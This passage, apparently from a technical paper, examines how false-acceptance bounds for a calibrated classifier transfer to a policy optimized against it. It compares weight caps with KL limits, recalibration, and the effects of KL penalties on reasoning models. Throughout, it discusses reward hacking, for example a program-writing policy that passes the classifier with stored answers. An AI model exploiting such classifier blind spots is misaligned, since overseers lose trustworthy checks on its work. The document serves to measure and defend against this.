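Suppose P copies Q 99% of the time and gives the same 1,000-token answer the other 1% of the time. If each token in that answer has a probability of about 37% under Q, the whole answer has a probability of e^−1000, which is ordinary for a text of that length. The KL divergence is 0.01 × (1,000 + ln 0.01) + 0.99 × ln 0.99, or 9.9 nats, so the KL bound is vacuous when ε is 0.1%.

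A sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of not containing the fixed answer. Every output in such a sample has a weight of 0.99, so the estimated divergence is −0.01 nats. A developer who rounded this to zero would report an error rate of 0.1%, although the true rate is at least 1% if the fixed answer is a false acceptance. A larger sample would solve the problem for this policy, but another policy could produce its fixed answer less often. If the answer appears once in 1,000 outputs and has a probability of e^−10,000 under Q, the divergence is about the same, and 90% of samples of 100 don't contain the answer.

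The choice of estimator also matters. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compared several on a small model, GPT-2, trained to write positive film reviews. The divergence was about 6.76 nats, for which the KL bound at an ε of 0.1% allows 99% false acceptances. With one sample per prompt, averaging the log weights gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16. The popular K3 estimator, applied to whole outputs, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. K3 is correct on average in theory, but it is a poor way to measure a finished policy because it contains the ratio Q/P, which becomes enormous when a sample includes a negative review, which the trained model almost never writes.

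Amini and colleagues' own estimator calculates the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at every position in the sampled outputs. Its estimates are never negative, and it reduced the standard deviation to 0.11 with almost no extra computation. But the estimate still depends on which outputs are sampled. For the policy with the fixed answer, a sample without that answer would give an estimate of only about 0.01 nats, because nearly all the divergence is at positions after the answer has begun.

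The sampled outputs must also come from P itself. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a token's ratio corrects the probability of the next token but not how often the policy reaches that point in the text. In experiments by Li and colleagues, some training runs collapsed with no warning sign in the KL measured on text from the sampling policy.

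A sample can miss the largest weight, so a cap on every weight has to be derived from how the policy generates outputs, as it can be for best-of-n, quantilizers and clipped policies. A sample can still bound how often outputs from P have weights above a chosen c, which is enough to use the error bound cε + P(w > c). Computing the weights requires no labels, so the sample can be large.

For example, suppose 3,000 calibration labels are clean and none of 30,000 new outputs from P has a weight above 2, a cap the developer chose in advance. The false-acceptance rate is then at most 0.26% with 95% confidence. For the policy with the fixed answer, about 300 of the 30,000 outputs would exceed the cap, and the bound would be about 1.4%. That policy's true rate is at most 1.1%, so this check works well where the KL bound is vacuous. It does not help after strong optimization, when most outputs exceed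 any useful cap.

### Fresh labels or the old bound

If people label m outputs from P and find no false acceptances, the rule of three bounds P's false-acceptance rate by 3/m, however far P is from Q. Under a cap of c, m clean labels from Q give a bound of 3c/m, so each is worth about 1/c of a label from P. Labels from Q lose value much faster under a KL limit. The table shows how many clean labels from P give the same bound as 3,000 clean labels from Q.

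| Limit on divergence | Bound from 3,000 old labels | New labels that give the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 2 | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| Cap of 16 | 1.6% | 186 |
| Cap of 100 | 10% | 29 |
| KL of 0.01 nats | 0.8% | 366 |
| KL of 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 79 |
| KL of 1 nat | 22% | 12 |
| KL of 3 nats | 53% | 4 |

At a KL divergence of 1 nat, reading 12 new outputs provides as much information as the entire old calibration set. A developer who can safely label a few hundred outputs from P should do so instead of relying on a KL bound.

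The old bound is still needed in some situations:

- Running P could cause harm before anyone has checked its outputs, as with an agent that controls real accounts.
- Labels are slow or expensive, for example when the right answer depends on how a patient fares months later.
- A failure would be irreversible, so even one during testing is too many.
- The policy changes so often that labellers cannot keep up.

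When the policy changes often, the better option is the one that needs fewer labels. For a target of 0.1%, 48,000 clean labels from Q cover every policy under a cap of 16, while labeling each version separately takes 3,000 new labels per version. Labeling from Q therefore needs fewer labels after 16 versions, or after about nine if all the certificates must hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

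The two approaches also work together. With a transferred bound of 1.6%, the first 3,000 outputs from P contain at most 48 false acceptances on average. A developer who can tolerate that many can release P and label its outputs as they appear; otherwise, someone has to review the outputs before users see them.

### Keeping the new labels independent

Recalibration fails because of the optimizer's curse if the developer uses the same new labels to choose the policy and to report its error rate. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a single safety margin, large enough to cover the worst underestimate of risk among all the candidates. The developer can then safely choose any candidate whose estimated risk plus the margin meets the target. This extends conformal policy control from a guarantee on average to one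 that holds with a stated confidence. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and the method needs a finite list of candidates and a fallback policy already known to be safe.

If each of 20 candidates has its own 3,000 clean labels, correcting for the number of candidates raises the limit from 0.10% to 0.20%, and the higher limit holds for all of them. It is usually cheaper to choose the policy with one set of labels and then label 3,000 new outputs from the chosen policy.

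Deciding when to stop labelling can cause the same problem. Suppose the first 3,000 labels contain a false acceptance, so the developer keeps labelling until the limit falls below 0.1%. That takes about 4,740 labels if the total stays at one false acceptance, or 6,300 if it reaches two. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, checking at all three points raises the chance of wrongly passing from 5% to about 9%. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives guarantees that hold however often the developer checks, including a version for shifts with known weights.

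The developer also can't fairly test a classifier on labels used to repair it. If the new version wasn't trained on the old labelled outputs, the developer can run it on them to get a valid ε without collecting new labels.

### Optimizing again after a repair

If the new labels reveal an error, the developer retrains the classifier to correct it and then optimizes the policy against the new version. In the program-writing example, the retrained classifier might reject stored answers but accept programs that work only on small inputs, and the next policy will then produce more of those. The latest labels came from the previous policy, so they don't measure the classifier's error on the new one.

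A developer can end this process at any point by fixing the classifier, finishing the optimization, labelling a new sample, and deploying the classifier and policy without further changes. The new bound is then valid even if another round would have changed both, so convergence matters only to developers who intend to keep alternating.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a condition under which such alternation settles down. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use returns the same model. Here the model is the classifier, and the data are labelled outputs from a policy optimized against it. The condition depends on three quantities:

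- The sensitivity is the most that the data distribution can move when the classifier's parameters change by one unit.
- β limits how quickly the gradient of the training loss changes as the parameters or the data change.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss, which must be above zero so that there is one clear best classifier.

Retraining converges to a single stable classifier if the sensitivity is below γ/β. Each round multiplies the distance from that classifier by at most sensitivity × β/γ. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to at most 0.1% of its starting value, but with a factor of 0.9, up to 35% can remain.

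Retraining can otherwise go on forever. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the true value is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 0.5, and 1 whenever it predicts less, so repeated retraining makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0. A classifier could cycle between two errors in the same way if each retraining used only the latest outputs. While the policy exploits one error, the data contain no examples of the other, so the retrained classifier may start accepting that other error again.

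Keeping old data is a partial remedy. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it includes data from earlier rounds. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites similar findings that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilize the feedback in generative models.

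The theorem does not cover neural-network classifiers, because their losses lack the required curvature. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that the guarantee disappears if any one assumption fails. But the theorem suggests another benefit of a KL penalty to a fixed Q, which is that it limits how sensitive the policy is to changes in the classifier's scores. If retraining changes no score by more than δ, the optimal penalized policy moves by at most δ/(2λ) in total variation distance. A change of 0.05 in the scores can move at most 8% of the probability at λ = 0.3, but almost all of it at λ = 0.01.

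A stable classifier is the best available one for the outputs that its own policy produces, but it may still be inaccurate. So the developer has to measure its error with new labels.

### Risk control under feedback

Some later methods control the error during the process as well as at the end. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start with a threshold so strict that it causes no errors, then lower it in small steps and collect new labels after each one. A new threshold is allowed if

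measured error at the new threshold + statistical margin + safety factor × reduction in the threshold ≤ target.

The developer may lower the threshold by 0.05 if the target is 5%, the measured error is 2%, the margin is 1% and the safety factor is 0.4. If the safety factor is at least as large as the sensitivity, every threshold in the sequence meets the target with the stated confidence. The method worked in a credit-scoring simulation with a 30% target and 2,000 applicants per round, even with some safety factors below the measured sensitivity.

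The sensitivity is usually unknown, so the developer must guess a safe value. The method also assumes that errors change gradually with the threshold, which seems unlikely for an optimized policy. In the program-writing example, the stored-answers program has the highest score, so the first threshold that accepts any program accepts only that one. Retraining could then fill the policy's output with that program in a single step.

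Mahrous and Di Pietro show that strong feedback makes some guarantees impossible. Let L be the most that the data distribution can shift, in total variation distance, per unit change in the model. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee informative prediction sets with the intended coverage at the stable point, however much data it uses. Below 1, the amount of data needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires about 4 times as much data as no feedback, and L = 0.9 about 100 times as much. More data is needed because feedback amplifies small differences. At L = 0.9, two situations that differ by 1 percentage point for any given model can differ by 10 points once each has settled.

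If we measure the distance between two classifiers by the largest difference in any score, the optimal KL-penalized policy has an L of at most 1/(2λ). A λ above 0.5 therefore keeps L below 1, although few developers use a penalty that strong.

In a test on real credit data with simulated responses from applicants, Mahrous and Di Pietro found that intervals calibrated on historical data fell well below their 90% coverage target as manipulation increased. Retraining and then calibrating on new data kept coverage close to 90%, but the intervals became much wider.

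A better classifier can also reduce the damage. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a classifier that uses only the causes of an outcome can stay accurate after people adapt to it, while one that uses features merely correlated with the outcome is prone to gaming.

The following signs should prompt a developer to repeat the audit or collect new labels:

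| Warning sign | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| The estimated KL is negative | The sample lacks the outputs that account for most of the divergence |
| One or two outputs account for most of the estimated KL | P has made a rare output far more common, and another sample could give a very different estimate |
| Q gives a sampled output zero probability | The KL and the largest weight are infinite, often because of top-p sampling during calibration |
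| Two programs give the same output different probabilities | The calculated weights may belong to a policy that nobody deployed |
| New labels show an error rate clearly above the transferred bound | An assumption is false, such as unchanged prompts or an unchanged classifier |
| Classifier scores rise but labellers accept no more outputs than before | Optimization is exploiting the classifier's errors |
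| The policy passes only after extra labels or a change of candidate | The true confidence is lower than the stated one |
| An error returns after an earlier repair | Retraining is cycling, and the classifier needs data from earlier rounds |

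## What the limit costs in capability

The inequalities that extend an error bound from Q to P apply to any event, including success at a task, so a limit that keeps errors rare also restricts how often P can succeed at tasks Q rarely solves. If Q solves a task 1% of the time, P can solve it at most 16% of the time under a weight cap of 16. If the limit is instead a KL divergence of 1.835 nats, the value for best-of-16, P can solve it at most about 55% of the time.

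Suppose a developer wants to raise the probability of a desired behavior from 1% to 90%. The limit must then allow a probability ratio of at least 90 or a KL divergence of at least 3.8 nats. If the classifier's false-acceptance rate before optimization, ε, is 0.1%, the bound on that rate after optimization is 9% with the ratio cap and about 65% with the KL limit. Keeping the bound at 1% with a cap of 90 requires an ε of about 0.011%, which takes 27,000 clean labels to show. With only the KL limit, ε would have to be about 10^−168, which no calibration set could show.

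In general, if Q succeeds with probability s₀ and the developer wants a success probability of s, the cap must be at least s/s₀. To keep the error bound within a target of τ, the cap must be at most τ/ε. Both conditions can hold only if ε ≤ τ × s₀/s, so the classifier has to be more accurate when Q is worse at the task. The table shows what it takes to reach 90% success, with error bounds for ε = 0.1%.

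| Success under Q | Cap needed | KL needed (nats) | Error bound from cap | Error bound from KL | Clean labels for 1% error at that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.37 | 0.18% | 10% | 540 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.76 | 0.9% | 35% | 2,700 |
| 1% | 90 | 3.82 | 9% | 65% | 27,000 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 5.89 | 90% | 90% | 270,000 |

These are minimum requirements, because they assume that Q has the same chance of success on every prompt. If Q always solves 1% of prompts and never solves the rest, P cannot solve any of the rest under any finite limit.

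The figures in the KL column also come from two different policies. If a policy needs all 3.82 nats to reach 90% success, its false-acceptance rate is only about 0.01%. The 65% false-acceptance rate comes from another policy with the same divergence. To tell the two apart, the developer would need labels showing whether P's outputs are correct. Under a cap of 90, a single policy can have both 90% successes and 9% false acceptances.

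### Ceilings on the average score

Developers often care more about the average score than about one rare task. For scores with normal or lighter tails under Q, the average gain is at most √(2σ²D), as given earlier, so doubling this ceiling takes four times the divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same square-root pattern in earlier experiments. Mroueh points out that no algorithm can exceed the ceiling, because it depends only on how Q's scores are distributed. If the upper tail under Q is somewhat heavier, the ceiling rises by a term proportional to D, but heavy tails also make a KL limit less protective.

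Under a cap, the ceiling is the average score of the top 1/c of Q's outputs, which a quantilizer achieves. The table compares the two ceilings with best-of-n for normally distributed scores, with gains measured in standard deviations above Q's average.

| n | Best-of-n | Best policy with a cap of n | Best policy with the KL of best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.97 | 1.92 |
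| 100 | 2.51 | 2.67 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.37 | 3.44 |

At n = 16, the cap allows a slightly larger gain than the KL limit, even though its error bound is 1.6% rather than 36%. So if scores are roughly normal, a developer who wants a higher average loses almost no gain by choosing the cap. The cap limits capability much more when the developer values rare successes, as with the task that can reach 55% under the KL limit but only 16% under the cap.

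### From the score to true quality

These ceilings apply to the score the developer optimizes, which may differ from true quality. For best-of-n, Mroueh shows that if the score is never wrong by more than η, the true gain differs from the gain in score by at most 2η times the total variation distance between the best-of-n policy and the original policy. That distance is at most 0.78 for best-of-16. If the score rises by 1.77σ, where σ is its standard deviation, the true gain is therefore at least 1.77σ − 1.56η.

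This helps little when the classifier has a blind spot. The classifier in the program-writing example gives the stored-answers program a score of 0.99 when the correct score is 0, so η is nearly the whole range of the score. For accept/reject decisions, the false-acceptance bound is more useful, because the share of acceptable outputs is at least the acceptance rate minus that bound. If the classifier accepts 95% of P's outputs, a cap of 90 guarantees that at least 86% are acceptable, while a KL limit of 3.82 nats guarantees only 30%.

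Mroueh also explains why true quality can fall while the score rises. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty, the true gain is at most the gain in score minus a term for how much the score overrates good outputs. If this term grows by at least δ for each nat of divergence, and we treat the policies optimized for the score and for true quality as equally far from Q, the ceiling on true gain is about √(2σ²D) − δD. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the ceiling peaks at 1.0 at a divergence of 2 nats and returns to zero at 8 nats. Past the peak, a tighter limit raises the ceiling on true quality, so the limit may not reduce capability.

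### How close best-of-n comes to the best policy

In the table of normal scores, best-of-n achieves 91% to 94% of the largest gain possible at its divergence in the rows from n = 2 to n = 1,000. It falls short because its weight at position u in the ranking is n·u^(n−1), while the optimal weights are proportional to e^(score/λ). The two are equal only if the score is a constant plus λ(n − 1) ln u, which means that scores have a maximum and fall below it by exponentially distributed amounts. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that this is the only exact match for single-step outputs.

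Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that best-of-n approaches the best KL-limited policy as outputs get longer, if n = e^D, every token is drawn independently from the same distribution, and the score is a sum of token scores. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to outputs in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and the score is a sum of contributions from neighbouring steps. A classifier that judges whole outputs may not produce either kind of score, since one wrong step can invalidate an otherwise correct proof.

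Another result from Yang and colleagues holds without either assumption. If a policy stays within the KL limit and its average score is within g of the best possible under that limit, its divergence from the optimal policy is at most g/λ, where λ is the penalty coefficient that would produce that optimum. When g/λ is small, the two policies must have similar false-acceptance rates, so a developer can't get a much lower rate by giving up only a little of the score.

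### The cost of sampling

Enforcing a cap by sampling from Q takes computing power in proportion to the cap. A quantilizer with a cap of 90 draws about 90 complete outputs for each one it delivers, or 45,000 tokens for a 500-token answer. Best-of-n needs more draws to reach the same success rate. If Q solves a task 1% of the time and the classifier is perfect, a quantilizer needs a cap of 90 to solve it 90% of the time, while best-of-n needs 229 draws and so has a cap of 229. Beirami and colleagues find that best-of-n with n below 1,000 gives very good trade-offs between KL divergence and how often the selected output outscores an ordinary one, but that can still mean hundreds of draws per answer.

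Blockwise best-of-n, an alternative that takes less compute, chooses among several continuations at regular points in the text. Beirami and colleagues report that it generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL with an n about ten times smaller. However, it weakens the error bound. Choosing between two continuations ten times gives a KL divergence of at most 1.93 nats, close to that of best-of-16, and takes about as much compute as generating two full outputs. But the cap c is 2^10, or 1,024, so at an ε of 0.1% the bound cε exceeds 100% and is vacuous.

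Training avoids repeated sampling because the finished model needs only one sample per answer. But the policy's divergence then has no cap unless the developer clips the policy when it generates outputs, which brings back some of the extra sampling.

### Reasoning models trained without a KL penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have decided that the KL penalty isn't worth the lost capability. *DAPO* (2025) describes a widely copied training recipe that drops the penalty as unnecessary, because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point. The recipe also replaces the learned reward model, which a policy can exploit, with a rule that checks the final answer. Without a limit on divergence, protection against false acceptances depends entirely on that rule.

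*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, lists several other recipes without the penalty, including Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo. In tests by the developers of another recipe, Open-Reasoner-Zero, the penalty seemed unnecessary and limited how much response length grew. But Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and also reported large improvements.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) gives the clearest example of a cost. Its developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model in stages, with and without a penalty at λ = 0.001. In the second stage, the penalty pulled the policy back until its divergence from the reference was close to zero, and the model's score on the AIME 2024 competition mostly stopped improving. The developers released models trained without the penalty. Putting K3 in the training loss, as this experiment did, penalizes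 KL(Q‖P), so the experiment measures the cost of a different limit from the one an error bound requires.

Elsewhere the difference is small. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), GRPO training raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.5% to 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it. On AIME problems, the version with the penalty scored slightly higher, 13.9% against 13.6%. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) found that in machine translation the penalty limited response length but not the improvement in quality.

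These experiments vary the penalty coefficient instead of holding the divergence at a chosen value, so they don't show how much accuracy a developer would lose at a limit of, say, 0.1 nats. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) comes closer to showing this by plotting reward against whole-output divergence for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics problems. With stronger penalties, the model reached the same training reward at a lower divergence. A limit could therefore prevent some of the divergence seen under weak penalties without lowering the training reward.

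### How far trained models move

For an ε of 0.1%, the KL bound becomes vacuous at 6.9 nats. Whether a trained model has passed that threshold depends on whether its reported divergence is per token or per output. The table gives both readings for three training runs, treating each figure as KL(P‖Q).

| Training run | Reported KL | Error bound if the figure is per output | Length at which the bound is vacuous if the figure is per token |
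|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.005 | 0.6% | 1,380 tokens |
| School mathematics, successful | 0.084 | 3.3% | 82 tokens |
| Harder mathematics, failed | 0.003 | 0.4% | 2,300 tokens |

In the first run, from *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), responses settled at about 700 tokens. If 0.005 is a per-token average, the divergence over the whole output is 3.5 nats and the error bound is 60%.

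The other two come from *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of language models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. It recommends watching for growing divergence as a sign that training is working, and warns that a run whose divergence stays tiny is unlikely to improve the model. In four more runs with a very low learning rate, the divergence stayed near 0.0002 and the policy barely changed. A developer who wants a tight error bound needs the divergence to stay small, but by the paper's guidance, small divergence suggests that training isn't working.

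Several studies report that reinforcement learning changes only a few tokens, which might suggest that the total divergence is small. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model's next-token distributions before and after training, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds ln 2. More than 83% of token positions showed almost no change after DAPO training, which has no KL penalty, and over 98% showed almost no change after SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe. *Rebellious Student* (2026) found that GRPO also left most positions close to the starting model on problems that the model rarely solved.

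Changing a small fraction of tokens can still produce a large divergence over a long output. In a 5,000-token solution, 17% of positions is 850 tokens. If the KL divergence averaged 0.01 nats at those positions, the total would be 8.5 nats and the bound would be vacuous.

The changed tokens also account for much of the improvement. When the Qwen team inserted a small share of the trained model's tokens into the original model's solutions, the accuracy gains gradually returned. Inserting similarly few of the original model's tokens into the trained model's solutions brought accuracy back down to the original level. Much of the divergence and much of the capability gain therefore probably occur at the same positions, which makes it hard to limit one without limiting the other.

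Even so, the gain may require far less divergence than training produces. If the model in *Self-Aligned Reward* had the same chance of success on every problem, raising that chance from 41.5% to 54.0% would require a cap of only 1.3 or a KL divergence of only 0.03 nats. At an ε of 0.1%, the error bound would be 0.13% with the cap and 1.7% with the KL limit. Real problems differ in difficulty, and the ones that Q rarely solves need much larger weights, so the true minimum is higher.

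### When a limit improves results

In some experiments, a limit made the model better. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that removing the penalty easily led to training collapse, and that a λ of just 0.0001 prevented it. A coefficient that small offers no protection against hacking, since a reward of 1 would offset the penalty on 10,000 nats of divergence. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps a penalty to stabilize long training runs and reduce overfitting to misleading rewards. It argues that the case for dropping the penalty often applies to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers).

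A limit can also keep the policy from wasting effort on bad outputs, which probably explains the small gains from control in Prinster and colleagues' sequence test.

Evidence is mixed on whether a penalty protects a model's other abilities. In *APO* (2025), a model that handles both images and text learned faster and did better on a reasoning benchmark without the penalty, but did consistently worse on general benchmarks. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared a λ of 0.05 with no penalty for Llama and Qwen models and found similar gains and forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting because it trains on the model's own current outputs.

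Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report a compatible result in *RL's Razor*. Reinforcement learning without a penalty moved the model less than supervised fine-tuning did for the same accuracy on a new task, and the divergence from the starting model on that task predicted how much the model forgot. A quadratic function of divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. They define this divergence as KL(Q‖P), so a developer can use a small value to judge forgetting but can infer very little from it about false acceptances.

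A KL penalty can also preserve bad behavior. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that any penalty above zero forces a trade-off between the average return, which includes the penalty, and the probability of bad outputs. At the optimum, every output that Q can produce keeps some probability, however low its reward. If Q already produces harmful outputs, suppressing them also uses some of the allowed divergence.

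### Moving the reference policy

Starting from a better Q also reduces the capability lost to the limit. If training on good demonstrations raises Q's success rate from 1% to 10%, reaching 90% takes a cap of 9 instead of 90, and a 1% error target takes 2,700 clean labels instead of 27,000. This training can move the model as far as the developer likes, as long as people label a new calibration set afterwards, because the new Q may make errors that the classifier misses more often. Using a stronger model as Q has the same advantage and also requires a new calibration set.

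Sometimes a change to the prompt may be enough to gain the capability. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changes a model's token probabilities most at the start of a response, where it favors particular opening words. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reinforcement learning added little accuracy beyond starting the original model's response with such a cue. If Q opens with the cue 1% of the time, a policy that always does so is at least 4.6 nats from Q, and the KL bound at 4.6 nats is 75%. If the developer instead adds the cue to Q and labels the resulting outputs, using the cue in the product adds no divergence.

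The developer can also calibrate in stages, treating each optimized policy as the next Q once people have labelled its outputs. Going from 1% to 90% success in two stages requires a cap of about 9.5 in each stage. Bounding the error at 1% in both stages takes about 2,850 clean labels per stage, or 5,700 in total, and somewhat more if both bounds must hold together with 95% confidence. Labelling 300 clean outputs from the final policy would take fewer labels, but staging bounds each policy's error before anyone runs it.

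Staged calibration works only if optimization leaves the error rate well below the permitted maximum. The first stage permits a false-acceptance rate of up to 1%, but the second needs a starting rate of about 0.1% or less. If the new labels show a rate above what the second stage needs, the developer has to repair the classifier or accept a smaller improvement.
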